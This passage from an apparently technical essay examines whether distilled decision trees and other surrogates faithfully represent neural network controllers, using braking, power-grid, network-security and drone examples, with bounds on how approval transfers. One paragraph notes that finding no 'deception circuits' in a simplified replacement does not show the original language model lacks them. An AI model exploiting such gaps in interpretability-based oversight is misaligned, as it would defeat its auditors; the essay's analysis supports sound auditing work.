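If the network stays in control, the tree's mistakes can't affect where the vehicle goes. Drift still matters because it undermines evidence from simulation. A collision rate measured over a thousand runs of the tree includes states that the network may never visit and leaves out states that it does visit. Dmitruka and Freivalds's grid tree, which outlasted its network, shows how far the tree's results can differ from the network's. A reviewer who wants the network's collision rate therefore needs to see it measured on the network itself.

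### Beyond the data: the vehicle at 30 m/s

The engineers collected data at speeds up to 20 m/s. At 30 m/s, the required braking distance is 30²/10 = 90 metres. The network brakes at

ReLU(2 × 30 − 10) + ReLU(2 × 30 − 30) = 50 + 30 = 80 metres.

The tree's only test puts 30 m/s in the same leaf as 11 m/s, so the tree brakes at 40 metres.

| Speed (m/s) | Required (m) | Network (m) | Tree (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
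| 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 25 | 62.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 30 | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| 40 | 160 | 120 | 40 |

At 30 m/s, both the network and the tree brake too late. The network hits the obstacle at 10 m/s and the tree at about 22 m/s. Above 20 m/s, the network continues along its last slope and falls short of the required distance by (v − 20)²/10 metres, which is small at first but grows quickly. The tree keeps the braking distance of its last leaf. Higher fidelity within the data does not help, because the 16-leaf tree with 99.5% fidelity has its last step at 38 metres and would brake even later.

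This is a general limit on trees. *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (2021) lists poor extrapolation as one of the two main problems of decision trees, including large ensembles. The network's straight line is typical too. According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, quickly become almost linear along any straight line from the origin once inputs fall outside the range of the training data. The paper proves this for two-layer networks. Such a network can fit a curve like v²/10 where it has data, but it won't continue the curve beyond that.

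*Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that the theorem covers only ReLU networks. The outputs of tanh networks, another common type, tend towards a constant outside the training range, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). A tanh braking network would therefore flatten as the tree does, though perhaps at a different level. *Exactness at Inference* also cites an earlier finding that ReLU networks can be arbitrarily confident far from their training data, so a confident output doesn't show that the input resembles that data.

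A careful reviewer of the tree would notice that 40 metres is too short above 20 m/s and might limit the approval to speeds up to 20 m/s. That would also be the right decision for the network, but partly by luck, because the tree doesn't show that the network brakes at 80 metres when travelling at 30 m/s, or that its braking distance keeps rising as speed increases beyond 10 m/s.

### Agreement and good behaviour off-distribution

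Whether the copy and the network still choose the same actions in new conditions is a separate question from whether either behaves well there. The braking example can produce different combinations of agreement and good behavior. Suppose a wet road halves the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², which doubles every stopping distance.

| Approach | Required (m) | Network (m) | Tree (m) | Same actions? | Outcome |
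|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, wet road | 80 | 40 | 40 | Yes | Both hit the obstacle at 14 m/s |
| 15 m/s, dry road | 22.5 | 20 | 40 | No | The tree stops, the network hits at 5 m/s |
| 30 m/s, dry road | 90 | 80 | 40 | No | The network hits at 10 m/s, the tree at 22 m/s |

On the wet road, the tree predicts the network's behavior perfectly, so a reviewer who tested the tree there would correctly reject both. But at 15 m/s, well within the range of the data, the tree passes a test that the network fails.

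Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, used a dataset of Californian house prices to measure how closely a linear formula fits a network's predictions and how accurate both models are. He trained a small ReLU network on the middle 80% of homes by income, fitted the formula to its predictions, and tested both models on the lowest and highest tenths. The fit is an R² value, where 1 means the formula accounts for all the variation in the network's predictions and 0 means it accounts for none. The errors are root mean squared errors against the actual prices.

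| Homes by income | Fit of copy to network | Network's error | Copy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

At both ends of the income range, the copy's fit to the network was a poor guide to its accuracy on real prices. Among the lowest incomes, the fit dropped sharply, yet the copy's error was slightly smaller than in the middle group. Among the highest incomes, the fit did not drop, but the network's own error grew so much that the copy predicted prices better than the network did.

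Eshbaugh attributes the collapse to the network's strongly non-linear behaviour at low incomes. Part of it may come from the measure, because R² divides the copy's error by the variation in the network's predictions, so the same absolute error gives a lower score in a group where those predictions vary little. The good fit at the top of the range is unlikely to carry over to trees, because a linear formula continues along a slope, much as a ReLU network does, whereas a tree's predictions would have stayed constant. Since predicting house prices involves no closed loop, the study can't show how a mismatch affects the rest of a run.

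### Simplified models on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, had tighter control over what counted as new. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on strings of nested brackets such as ([]){}, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict the right closing bracket, the model has to find the latest opening bracket that is still unmatched. An attention layer does this by scoring every earlier position and drawing mostly on those with the highest scores.

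Friedman and colleagues simplified that layer in three ways. The first version kept only a few dimensions of the vectors that determine the scores. The second replaced each vector with the nearest of a small set of typical ones. They fitted both to 1,000 training strings. The third needed no data and put all the weight on the highest-scoring position.

On new strings with familiar bracket patterns, a version with four of the original 32 dimensions made the same predictions as the full model nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns with no deeper nesting, the full model was still almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version often made different predictions. On strings with deeper nesting, the full model was right about 75% of the time, and the four-dimensional version did worse, failing at some depths that the full model could handle. A third version did slightly better than the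 full model on these deeper strings, after matching it on every other test.

A similar gap appeared in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. The researchers trained the models on Java, then simplified one attention head at a time. For one head, agreement on words that had already appeared in the function was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other programming languages. But deeper nesting within Java produced no clear gap, so not every kind of novelty reduces agreement.

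These percentages are weak evidence about distilled trees, because a transformer with one simplified part is still mostly the original network, whereas a distilled tree shares nothing with its network except the training answers. The models also predict symbols in fixed text, where a mistake doesn't change the next input. The results do show that a copy can match the original almost perfectly on familiar data and still diverge from it where the original works well. The direction of the error can also depend on how one simplifies the model.

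Lakkaraju and colleagues used sets of if-then rules as copies, which are closer to decision trees. The rules imitated a five-layer network on three datasets, each with records from two places: bail decisions in two states, school results in two districts and health records in two counties. They fitted the rules to one place and tested them on the other. With MUSE, a standard method, fidelity fell by more than a fifth on every dataset. Their own method, ROPE, penalises a rule set for the worst mismatch found when each case is changed slightly.

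| Data | MUSE, first place | MUSE, second place | ROPE, first place | ROPE, second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| School results | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Health | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The ROPE figures are for a version with a separate rule set for each cluster of cases. So a copy can be made much more robust to shifts without losing fidelity in the original setting. But it is protected only against shifts like those used in fitting it, which probably wouldn't include a jump from 20 to 30 m/s. Even the best of these copies disagreed with the network in more than a fifth of cases in the new setting.

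### Distilled controllers in new conditions

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five kinds of change a controller can face: changes in the starting states, the observations, the implementation of the policy, the dynamics of the environment and the reward. They found that the ranking of learning methods depended on the kind of change, so strong results under one kind are no evidence of strong results under another. Once a controller has finished learning, a change in the reward affects only how good its actions are. The other four can also affect which states occur or which actions the controller takes, and therefore how closely a copy matches it.

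In Verma and colleagues' racing experiment, the network was faster than the program on the two training tracks, with laps of 54 seconds against 62 on the easier one. On four tracks not used in training, the program finished every time, while the network always crashed after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. The program also did better when the two sensors it relied on failed half the time, covering 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network.

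These results strongly support deploying the program, but they would be a dangerous basis for approving the network. Reviewers could have watched the program finish on four new tracks, approved the network, and then seen it crash on all four. The program was not a pure copy of the network, since the search also considered the reward when choosing among programs.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program succeeded because it drove more slowly, and that its form as a program mattered little. So they trained new networks with half the reward for forward speed. Thirteen of 30 learned to finish the easier training track, and of these, 76% and 69% also finished the two related new tracks. Four of 15 learned the harder one, and all four finished both of its new tracks. Rajabpour and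 colleagues suspect that faster programs would crash too. If they are right, the imitation had changed the car's speed, which determined whether it crashed, and a test on the training tracks would have shown only a slower lap.

In a more recent test, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*) extracted logical rules from simulated robots trained in a small warehouse with 32 shelves, then checked the rules against recorded behaviour in harder and larger layouts with up to 80 shelves. The match fell for every action, most of all in the larger layouts. The rule for loading a shelf held up best, probably because loading makes sense in only one situation, whereas a robot can replace one turn with several others. But the overall match was below 30% even in the original warehouse, so the rules were a weak copy to begin with.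 If the new recordings came from agents retrained in the larger layouts, part of the fall also reflects a change of policy. Changing the distance between landmarks made less difference in a second task, in which two agents guard one of two landmarks against a third agent.

Reading a tree can expose this kind of weakness before any test does. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal in a grid world while avoiding lava. Its policy was a decision tree trained directly by reinforcement learning. Inspection showed that the tree had not captured the task, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. A new tree, trained on varied layouts, solved them. The inspection was conclusive because the tree was the policy the agent ran. The same work reports that trees distilled from a network often lose a lot of information. The network might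 therefore not share a flaw found in its distilled tree, and a tree that looks sound could come from a network that gets stuck.

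## Whether the copy shows what the network relies on

A reviewer usually reads the conditions in a tree as reasons, such as "brake, because the obstacle is within 40 metres". If the reasons make sense, the reviewer will expect sensible actions even in states that nobody tested. Fidelity can't justify this expectation, because it measures only whether the tree and the network chose the same action, not which inputs led them to it.

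### Same action, different inputs

Suppose the braking vehicle measures its distance to the obstacle with both a radar and a camera, and the two readings agree throughout the test data. The network uses the camera reading, while the tree uses the radar reading. Fidelity is still 87.5% on the range out to 100 metres. A reviewer sees that the tree relies on radar, knows that radar works in fog, and approves the controller for foggy days.

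In fog, the camera overestimates every distance by a quarter. At 20 m/s the network brakes when the camera reads 40 metres, but the obstacle is then only 32 metres away, and the vehicle hits it at about 9 m/s. The tree would have stopped the vehicle in time, so the reviewer's reasoning was sound for the tree but not for the network that was actually driving.

A test in fog would have revealed the difference, because the tree and the network would have chosen different actions. In this sense, having the same reasons means choosing the same actions across a wider set of states, including states where inputs that normally vary together don't. If the tree and the network agreed in all of those states, it wouldn't matter in practice whether they reached their answers in the same way. Reviewers look at reasons because they can't test all of those states.

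Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace the use of fidelity as evidence about reasons to what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. One direction of this assumption is useful, because if the tree and the network choose different actions, the tree misdescribes the network at least in that state. But the inference from same predictions to same reasoning fails in the fog case. Such failures usually come from correlated inputs, and *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that these correlations can let even a copy with perfect fidelity hide a problem in the original model.

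Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning) from plausibility (how convincing people find it). They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need one. So when a domain expert finds a tree's rules sensible, that is evidence about the tree, but only experiments on the network can show whether it follows similar rules.

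### A power-grid tree with different priorities

The fog example is invented, but Dmitruka and Freivalds found something similar in their power-grid study. Their simulated grid has 14 substations and 20 lines. At each five-minute step, the controller can choose among 219 actions to keep lines from overloading. Most of these actions change how equipment is connected. A run ends when the grid fails or after 6,048 steps (three weeks). The network outputs a probability for each action. For every stressed state they recorded, they drew three actions from those probabilities and fitted their 100-leaf tree to the results. They also fitted a random forest, which combines 100 much larger trees.

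| Controller | Agrees with network's first choice | Picks one of network's top three | Average steps survived | Three-week runs completed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | | | 1,584 | 3 |
| Network | | | 3,884 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 99.9% | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 93.8% | 4,728 | 59 |

The 99.9% is less impressive than it sounds. In stressed states the network mostly chooses between two actions, and one leaf of the tree, which covers 89.6% of the samples, always gives the more common one. A rule that always chose that action might also have landed in the top three most of the time. Fidelity was also a poor guide to results here, since the forest agreed with the network much less often than the tree did but kept the grid running just as long.

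Dmitruka and Freivalds used permutation importance to find out what each model relied on. This method shuffles the values of one input across the recorded states, which breaks its connection to everything else, and measures how much worse the model then does. For the network, the most important input was the loading of one line, and the most important group of inputs was line loading. For the tree and the forest, the most important input was a certain element's busbar (a common connection point in a substation), and the most important group was grid connections.

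The two kinds of input in this comparison are correlated, because switching a connection changes the load on the lines, and Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that permutation importance needs care in such cases. Their choice of data may also have contributed to the difference. They kept only states with a heavily loaded line, so checking whether the grid was stressed at all may have been of little use in the tree. But neither point gives a reviewer grounds to assume that the tree and the network rely on the same information.

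The difference would change a reviewer's concerns. Dmitruka and Freivalds note that the tree's rules could generalise poorly if the same connections occurred under different electrical conditions. That is a sensible concern about the tree, but a more urgent question for the network might be what happens when a line's load sensor fails. A reviewer who had read only the tree would have less reason to ask that.

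Dmitruka and Freivalds propose to deploy the tree, which avoids this problem. But if reviewers had approved the tree on this record and operators had then run the network, the operators would have been running a worse controller than the one approved. The reviewers would have expected about 59 of 100 runs to last three weeks, but only 37 would have. They might also have set conditions for faults that the network didn't share. For example, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit in one run, although it completed the three weeks.

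One explanation for the tree's better results also casts doubt on the 78.3% fidelity figure. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network, which chose at random according to its probabilities, sometimes picked a poor action, whereas the tree always picks the same action in a given state. At the end of training, the network's probabilities were still spread, on average, about as widely as an even choice among four actions. If the network also chose at random in the test runs, as this explanation implies, the fidelity figure measures the tree's agreement with the network's most probable action rather than the action it would have taken, and agreement with the running network was probably lower.

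A distilled tree can also outperform the network it copies. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a tree did much better than its network at landing a simulated spacecraft, although trees did much worse than their networks at controlling two simulated walking and running robots. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the network will perform at least as well as the tree.

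### Trees as fault-finders

Even a copy that misrepresents what the network relies on can be useful to someone looking for faults. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that extracts decision trees from models that classify internet traffic. Jacobs and colleagues used it to check whether published models had learned anything about security or only quirks of their training data.

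Trustee draws a random part of the training data, often 30%, fits a tree to the model's answers, and adds the cases the tree got wrong to the data before the next round. After about 50 rounds, it takes the tree with the highest fidelity and keeps only the few branches that cover the most cases. It repeats the whole procedure about ten times and returns the tree that agrees best with the others. Jacobs and colleagues added this last step because single trees varied. In 50 extractions from one model, most trees agreed closely with the rest, but a few matched them in only about 80% of cases.

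One of the published models was a neural network that distinguished encrypted traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from ordinary traffic. It read the first 784 bytes of each recording and was almost perfectly accurate on its test data. Trustee extracted a tree with three tests, each on a single byte, and the tree reproduced all of the neural network's decisions.

None of the three bytes had anything to do with VPNs. All the ordinary recordings began with an Ethernet header, a block of addressing information, but about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked one, so the same position held different things in the two groups. In VPN recordings, byte 49 was the protocol number, either 6 or 17. In ordinary recordings, it was part of a machine's hardware address and was nearly always greater than 17. The tree's top test was whether byte 49 was at most 17.

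Jacobs and colleagues then checked this on the network by overwriting the three bytes in the VPN recordings with values typical of ordinary traffic. If the network had followed the tree's rule, it would have misclassified every VPN recording. They also altered longer stretches of bytes. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of cases caught, and a perfect score is 1.

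| Bytes altered | Network's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| The tree's three bytes (43, 47 and 49) | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes the tree used made no difference to the network. Despite its perfect fidelity, the tree had named the wrong inputs, or at least inputs the network could do without. But the suspicion it raised was correct, because the network did depend on quirks near the start of the recordings. When Jacobs and colleagues altered enough of them, the network did about as well as a coin toss, though some of the drop may have come from how unnatural the heavily altered recordings were. An engineer who masked the three bytes the tree named would not have fixed the problem.

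In another case, a random forest detected Heartbleed attacks, in which an attacker tricks a server into leaking the contents of its memory. Trustee's tree separated the attacks from everything else with one test on the size of the server's largest reply. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that input, the time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. They looked into why and found that the recorded attackers had never closed their connections. They then generated 1,000 new attacks that did close the connection, and the forest detected none.

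A third model classified attacks using 4,480 inputs, most of them single bits from packet headers. Its tree relied on a field that counts down as a packet travels between networks. In the training data, all the attacks came from outside the network and all the harmless traffic from inside, so this field distinguished the two. Jacobs and colleagues tested the model on real traffic from a university campus, where its average F1 score fell from 0.999 to 0.282. It recognised none of 1,344 attempts to overload a server.

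In all, they examined seven published models and found evidence of a shortcut or a likely weakness on new data in every one. They chose models whose code and data were public, so the sample doesn't show how common such faults are. But the models had excellent reported accuracy, and small, imperfect trees were enough to show where to look for the faults.

### Why a clean tree proves little

In each of these three cases, the tree suggested a fault and an experiment on the original model confirmed it. The VPN tree was wrong about the details, but that mattered little because the conclusion rested on the experiment. A tree with no visible fault doesn't suggest which experiment to run. To rule out a fault in the network, the reviewer would have to test every state in which one might occur, which is the work that reading a tree was meant to avoid. Jacobs and colleagues accept this limit on their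 own tool, writing that finding one such bias proves a model can't be trusted, but finding none doesn't mean that it can.

In the Heartbleed case, testing only the tree would probably not have revealed the deployed forest's failure. The new attacks used the same packet sizes as the old ones, so the tree's check on reply size would presumably still have caught them. The forest missed all 1,000 attacks that Jacobs and colleagues ran.

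A tree can also raise false alarms. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The fitted model would then have matched the scores by using an input that COMPAS never used.

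A reviewer who can experiment on the original model can usually identify a false alarm of this kind easily, by changing the suspect input and rerunning the model. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders couldn't do this and the dispute continued. A surrogate therefore helps find faults only if reviewers can also query the deployed model, because they can't confirm or rule out a fault from the tree alone.

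### Clean proxies for language models

Researchers who study language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Many replace parts of a model with a simpler network whose components are easier to interpret, then look for mechanisms in the replacement. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who find no "deception circuits" in the replacement can't say that the original model has passed the test, because two networks can produce the same output by different computations. The researchers can conclude only that they didn't find the mechanism in the replacement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related point that an explanation taken from a replacement model is first of all an explanation of the replacement.

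Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The original model computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, which takes two ReLU units per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Olah trained a replacement to imitate this model while using as few active units as possible. On varied data, it learned almost exactly the same units as the original. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The replacement then used a unit to recognise that input and produce the whole answer at once, which no unit in the original does. Its output on the repeated input was right, but a reader of the replacement would conclude that the original had memorised that input.

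The extra unit appeared because it let the replacement handle a common input with fewer active units, so the pressure to be simple caused the misleading explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar effect in replacements that span several layers. When the original worked in several steps, the replacement could produce the same output by adding up one-step shortcuts, and penalties on complexity encouraged this. Limits on the size of a decision tree may well have the same effect, since a small tree has to favour the inputs that summarise the most cases.

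Olah's partial remedy is to train the replacement to match both the original's outputs and its slopes, meaning how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This removed the memorising unit almost completely. The remedy wouldn't work directly for an ordinary decision tree, whose output is constant within each leaf and so has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Barez and colleagues suggest intervening on matching parts of the proxy and the original and checking that both respond in the same way. For a tree and a network, the simplest version is to change one input at a time. In the braking example, if a tester changed the camera reading but not the radar reading, the network's action would change and the tree's would not.

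In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this type on eleven language models to find out whether a model whose internals researchers can inspect can stand in for one they can only query. One of their tests, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage. For each question, they calculated how strongly a model favoured yes over no, then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage and recorded how much that preference changed. The change is the sentence's attribution, a measure of how much the answer depended on it.

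For every pair of models, they calculated one squared correlation for the preferences and another for the attributions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.718 for preferences and 0.451 for attributions. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions fell to 0.168. Across seven test settings, models agreed more on answers than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

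Part of the gap comes from how the preferences are pooled. Two models that usually answer correctly will both favour yes on one set of questions and no on the other, which raises the correlation even if their finer preferences are unrelated. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the figures were 0.498 for preferences and 0.428 for attributions. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed more than preferences did. These results don't support a general claim that models agree on the answer but not on the reasons for it. For an auditor, the low agreement on attributions matters more than the gap. Measurement noise alone doesn't explain that low agreement, because when Chlenski and colleagues repeated the measurements, the results matched with a squared correlation of at least 0.913.

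Similar internals were also weak evidence of similar attributions. The open models had very similar patterns of attention to earlier words, with a median agreement of 0.904, yet one model's attention explained almost none of another's attributions (0.002). Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither matching predictions nor matching mechanisms implies matching attributions, and they recommend testing a surrogate on the kind of claim it will be used to support.

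These surrogates were trained independently, whereas a distilled tree learns from the network's own answers, so the exact figures don't carry over to the tree. But Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, found the same problem among closely related models. They compared three sizes of the Llama-2 language model on two text classification tasks. The smallest was about three to six percentage points less accurate than the largest, but the words that mattered most to each model generally overlapped little.

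A surrogate that often disagrees with the original policy's actions can still help find the reasons for them. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tested how well one language model could identify the information behind another's actions. Some models that reproduced the actions less often identified this information as well as, or better than, models that reproduced them more often.

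Chlenski and colleagues also looked for questions on which a surrogate's reasons were more reliable. They used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the remaining questions, it was right 47% of the time. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident of its answer didn't improve its accuracy.

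## The argument that approval carries over, premise by premise

A tree that misrepresents the network's reasons may still support an approval, because some requirements don't depend on reasons. If a vehicle has to brake in time, it doesn't matter which inputs led the network to brake. The argument for approving the network on the strength of the tree then looks like this:

1. The tree has the property.
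2. The tree and the network agree closely enough.
3. The property survives the remaining disagreement.
4. Therefore, the network has the property.

A proof can establish that the tree has the property, and a fidelity figure is evidence that the tree and the original policy agree closely. Neither shows what happens in states where the two disagree. For example, in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) extracted a one-line program from a network that balances an inverted pendulum. The program pushes with a force of −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity, and they proved that the pendulum never falls while the program controls it. They warned that the proof doesn't automatically extend to the network, because the network may behave in ways the program doesn't capture.

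### A sound tree and a faulty network

The braking example shows how the argument can fail even when a reviewer checks the tree perfectly. The required braking distance, v²/10, rises with speed, so the reviewer only has to check the highest speed in each leaf. The vehicle needs 10 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s, and the tree brakes at exactly those distances. It therefore brakes in time at every speed up to 20 m/s. Its fidelity is 87.5% or 97.5%, depending on the maximum distance the engineers test.

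The network doesn't have the property. At 15 m/s it brakes at 20 metres, but the required distance is 22.5. Its braking distance equals the required one only at 0, 10 and 20 m/s and is too short at every speed in between.

A better surrogate wouldn't help. Suppose the engineers replace the tree with a formula that brakes at exactly v²/10 metres. The formula and the network disagree only where the network brakes too late, which is 0.8% of the states out to 100 metres and 0.2% of those out to 500. Fidelity rises to 99.2% over the shorter range and 99.8% over the longer one, and the formula has the property by definition. But the network is as faulty as before, and it violates the property in every state where the two still disagree.

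Low fidelity, on the other hand, can be harmless. A different network that brakes at 60 metres at every speed would agree with the tree in only 65% of states out to 100 metres. It would still have the property, because it never brakes later than the tree does. The property carries over here because of the direction of the disagreements, which fidelity does not measure.

The argument can also go wrong the other way, when the tree has a fault that the network lacks. Suppose a second requirement is that the vehicle must not brake more than 20 metres earlier than necessary. Just above 10 m/s, the tree brakes almost 30 metres too early, but the network never brakes early. A reviewer who read only the tree would reject the network for a fault it doesn't have, and the engineers might then retrain it and introduce a real fault.

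### Why the risks differ by at most H times ε

There is a way to get from agreement to a property without knowing anything about the direction of the disagreements. Start the tree and the network in the same state and give both the same chance events, such as the same gusts of wind. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. If they never disagree during a run, the run ends in the same way for both. The network can therefore have a collision that the tree avoids only in a run with at least one disagreement:

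P(collision with network) ≤ P(collision with tree) + P(at least one disagreement in the run).

The chance of at least one disagreement is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step. With H decisions in a run and an average disagreement rate of ε per decision, that sum is H · ε, so

P(collision with network) ≤ P(collision with tree) + H · ε.

The same reasoning works with the two models swapped, so their risks differ by at most H · ε. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves a more general version. If the total payoff of a run lies between 0 and R, two policies differ in expected payoff by at most R times the share of runs in which they disagree at least once. Here R is 1, because the payoff depends only on whether a collision happens.

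This bound is smaller than the H²ε bound on penalties added up over a run, which goes back to Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). The bound for a single event lacks the second factor of H because the event counts only once, however many steps follow.

But even H · ε grows quickly. Dmitruka and Freivalds's power-grid tree matched its network's first choice in 78.3% of stressed test states. At that rate, the bound exceeds 100% after five stressed decisions and is no longer informative.

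Without further assumptions, the bound can't be improved. Foster and colleagues point out that an environment with only three states can reach the worst case. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from a frozen lake game, where a copy matches the original policy in every state but one, and in that state it steps into a hole in the ice. The paper therefore recommends simulating the learned policy itself and comparing results. When a tree is approved, the reverse may happen, with the tree avoiding the hole and the deployed network stepping into it.

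### Which states ε refers to

The ε in the bound is the disagreement rate averaged over the H steps of actual runs, in the environment where the network will operate, so it isn't necessarily one minus the fidelity a study reports. Fidelity measured on an even grid of speeds and distances doesn't give this average. Neither does fidelity measured on a dataset from which the engineers have removed the calm states, or on the mixture of runs that VIPER collects while fitting a tree.

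The runs can come from either model. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the preprint that introduced DAgger, state one guarantee for errors on the original policy's runs and another for errors on the copy's own runs. For a single event, both give a bound of H · ε. Foster and colleagues explain that the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so the share of runs with any disagreement is the same whichever model is in control. The average ε may differ between the two sets of runs, because it also counts steps after the first disagreement, but either value gives a valid bound.

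H · ε is also the average number of disagreements per run, so it is harder than fidelity to make look good. Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle at a steady 15 m/s, with the network in control and making ten decisions a second. The tree would brake from 40 metres and the network brakes from 20, so they disagree on about 13 decisions. If the run starts 100 metres away, it has about 73 decisions and ε is 18%. If it starts 500 metres away, it has about 340 decisions and ε is 3.9%. The longer approach improves fidelity, but H · ε is about 13 in both cases. Since the bound is far above 1, it gives no assurance about this network, which does hit the obstacle.

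The bound no longer holds if the environment changes, because the change affects which states occur. The engineers may have measured ε accurately on approaches at up to 20 m/s, but at 30 m/s the tree brakes at 40 metres and the network at 80, so their actions will differ on every approach.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, prove that even ε = 0 gives no protection. They consider a policy that recommends actions to a group of agents, much as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers, and a copy of that policy. In their example, the copy makes the same recommendations as the original in every state that occurs while all the agents follow them. When one agent stops following them, the group reaches a state outside that set. The copy's recommendations there may be bad, and an agent may be able to gain more by disobeying the copy than by disobeying the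 original, with a difference that grows in proportion to H. More recordings of the original policy wouldn't help, since none of them would contain the new state. Drones that share their airspace with someone else's drones could face the same problem.

### The drone study

Farooq and Iqbal make the transfer argument explicitly and test it. Their simulated drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells and must find three fixed targets within 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 messages to the drones within eight cells. Training rewarded the drones for captures and penalised collisions. The main experiments use five drones.

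For each drone, Farooq and Iqbal fitted a decision tree to 100,000 recorded decisions. The trees have about 1,800 tests and as many leaves, and match the networks in 97.9% of held-out decisions. The figure is 98.2% with three drones and 96.8% with seven. Nobody can read 1,800 tests as a whole, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the parts that lead to possible collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes. They treat the full trees as something to verify with software.

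The software is PRISM, which calculates the probability of events in a Markov chain, a model that lists the possible next states of a system and the probability of each. To fit the drones into PRISM, Farooq and Iqbal changed them in two ways:

- **Random errors.** At each leaf, the model usually takes the tree's action but sometimes takes a random one. The better the leaf's action matched held-out data, the rarer the random actions are. On average, the model follows the leaf 94% of the time.
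- **Simplified neighbours.** PRISM examines the drones two at a time. The other drones move according to statistics from 1,000 separate runs, grouped into 48 kinds of situation. The collision risk for the team is at most the sum of the risks for all pairs, of which five drones have ten.

PRISM verified a statistical model built from the trees, not the trees themselves, so the premise "the tree has the property" is only partly established. The random errors represent disagreements with the network, but the network's real choices in those states aren't random and could be worse.

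Farooq and Iqbal estimate that simplifying the neighbours could shift each pair's collision risk by up to 0.08 percentage points. For seven drones, which form 21 pairs, they add this up to 1.68 points and mistakenly write that the total would still be well below their 1% limit. Adding 1.68 points to the verified risk of 0.41% gives 2.09%. For five drones, which form 10 pairs, the verified risk of 0.3% could rise to 1.1%, which is also over the limit. These are worst cases, and the actual error is probably much smaller.

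The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. It found all three targets in time in 43.8% of runs, below the required 50%. It also missed the requirement on how well the drones divided up their roles.

Farooq and Iqbal then state the H · ε bound. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, it adds 4.2 to the verified collision probability of 0.003. They call the result vacuous because no probability can exceed 1. Counting runs that contain a disagreement, instead of counting individual decisions, would hardly tighten the bound unless the disagreements were concentrated in a few runs. If they were spread independently over the steps, 98.6% of runs would contain at least one.

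They therefore simulated the networks themselves for 10,000 runs:

| Requirement | Limit | Verified model of the trees | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
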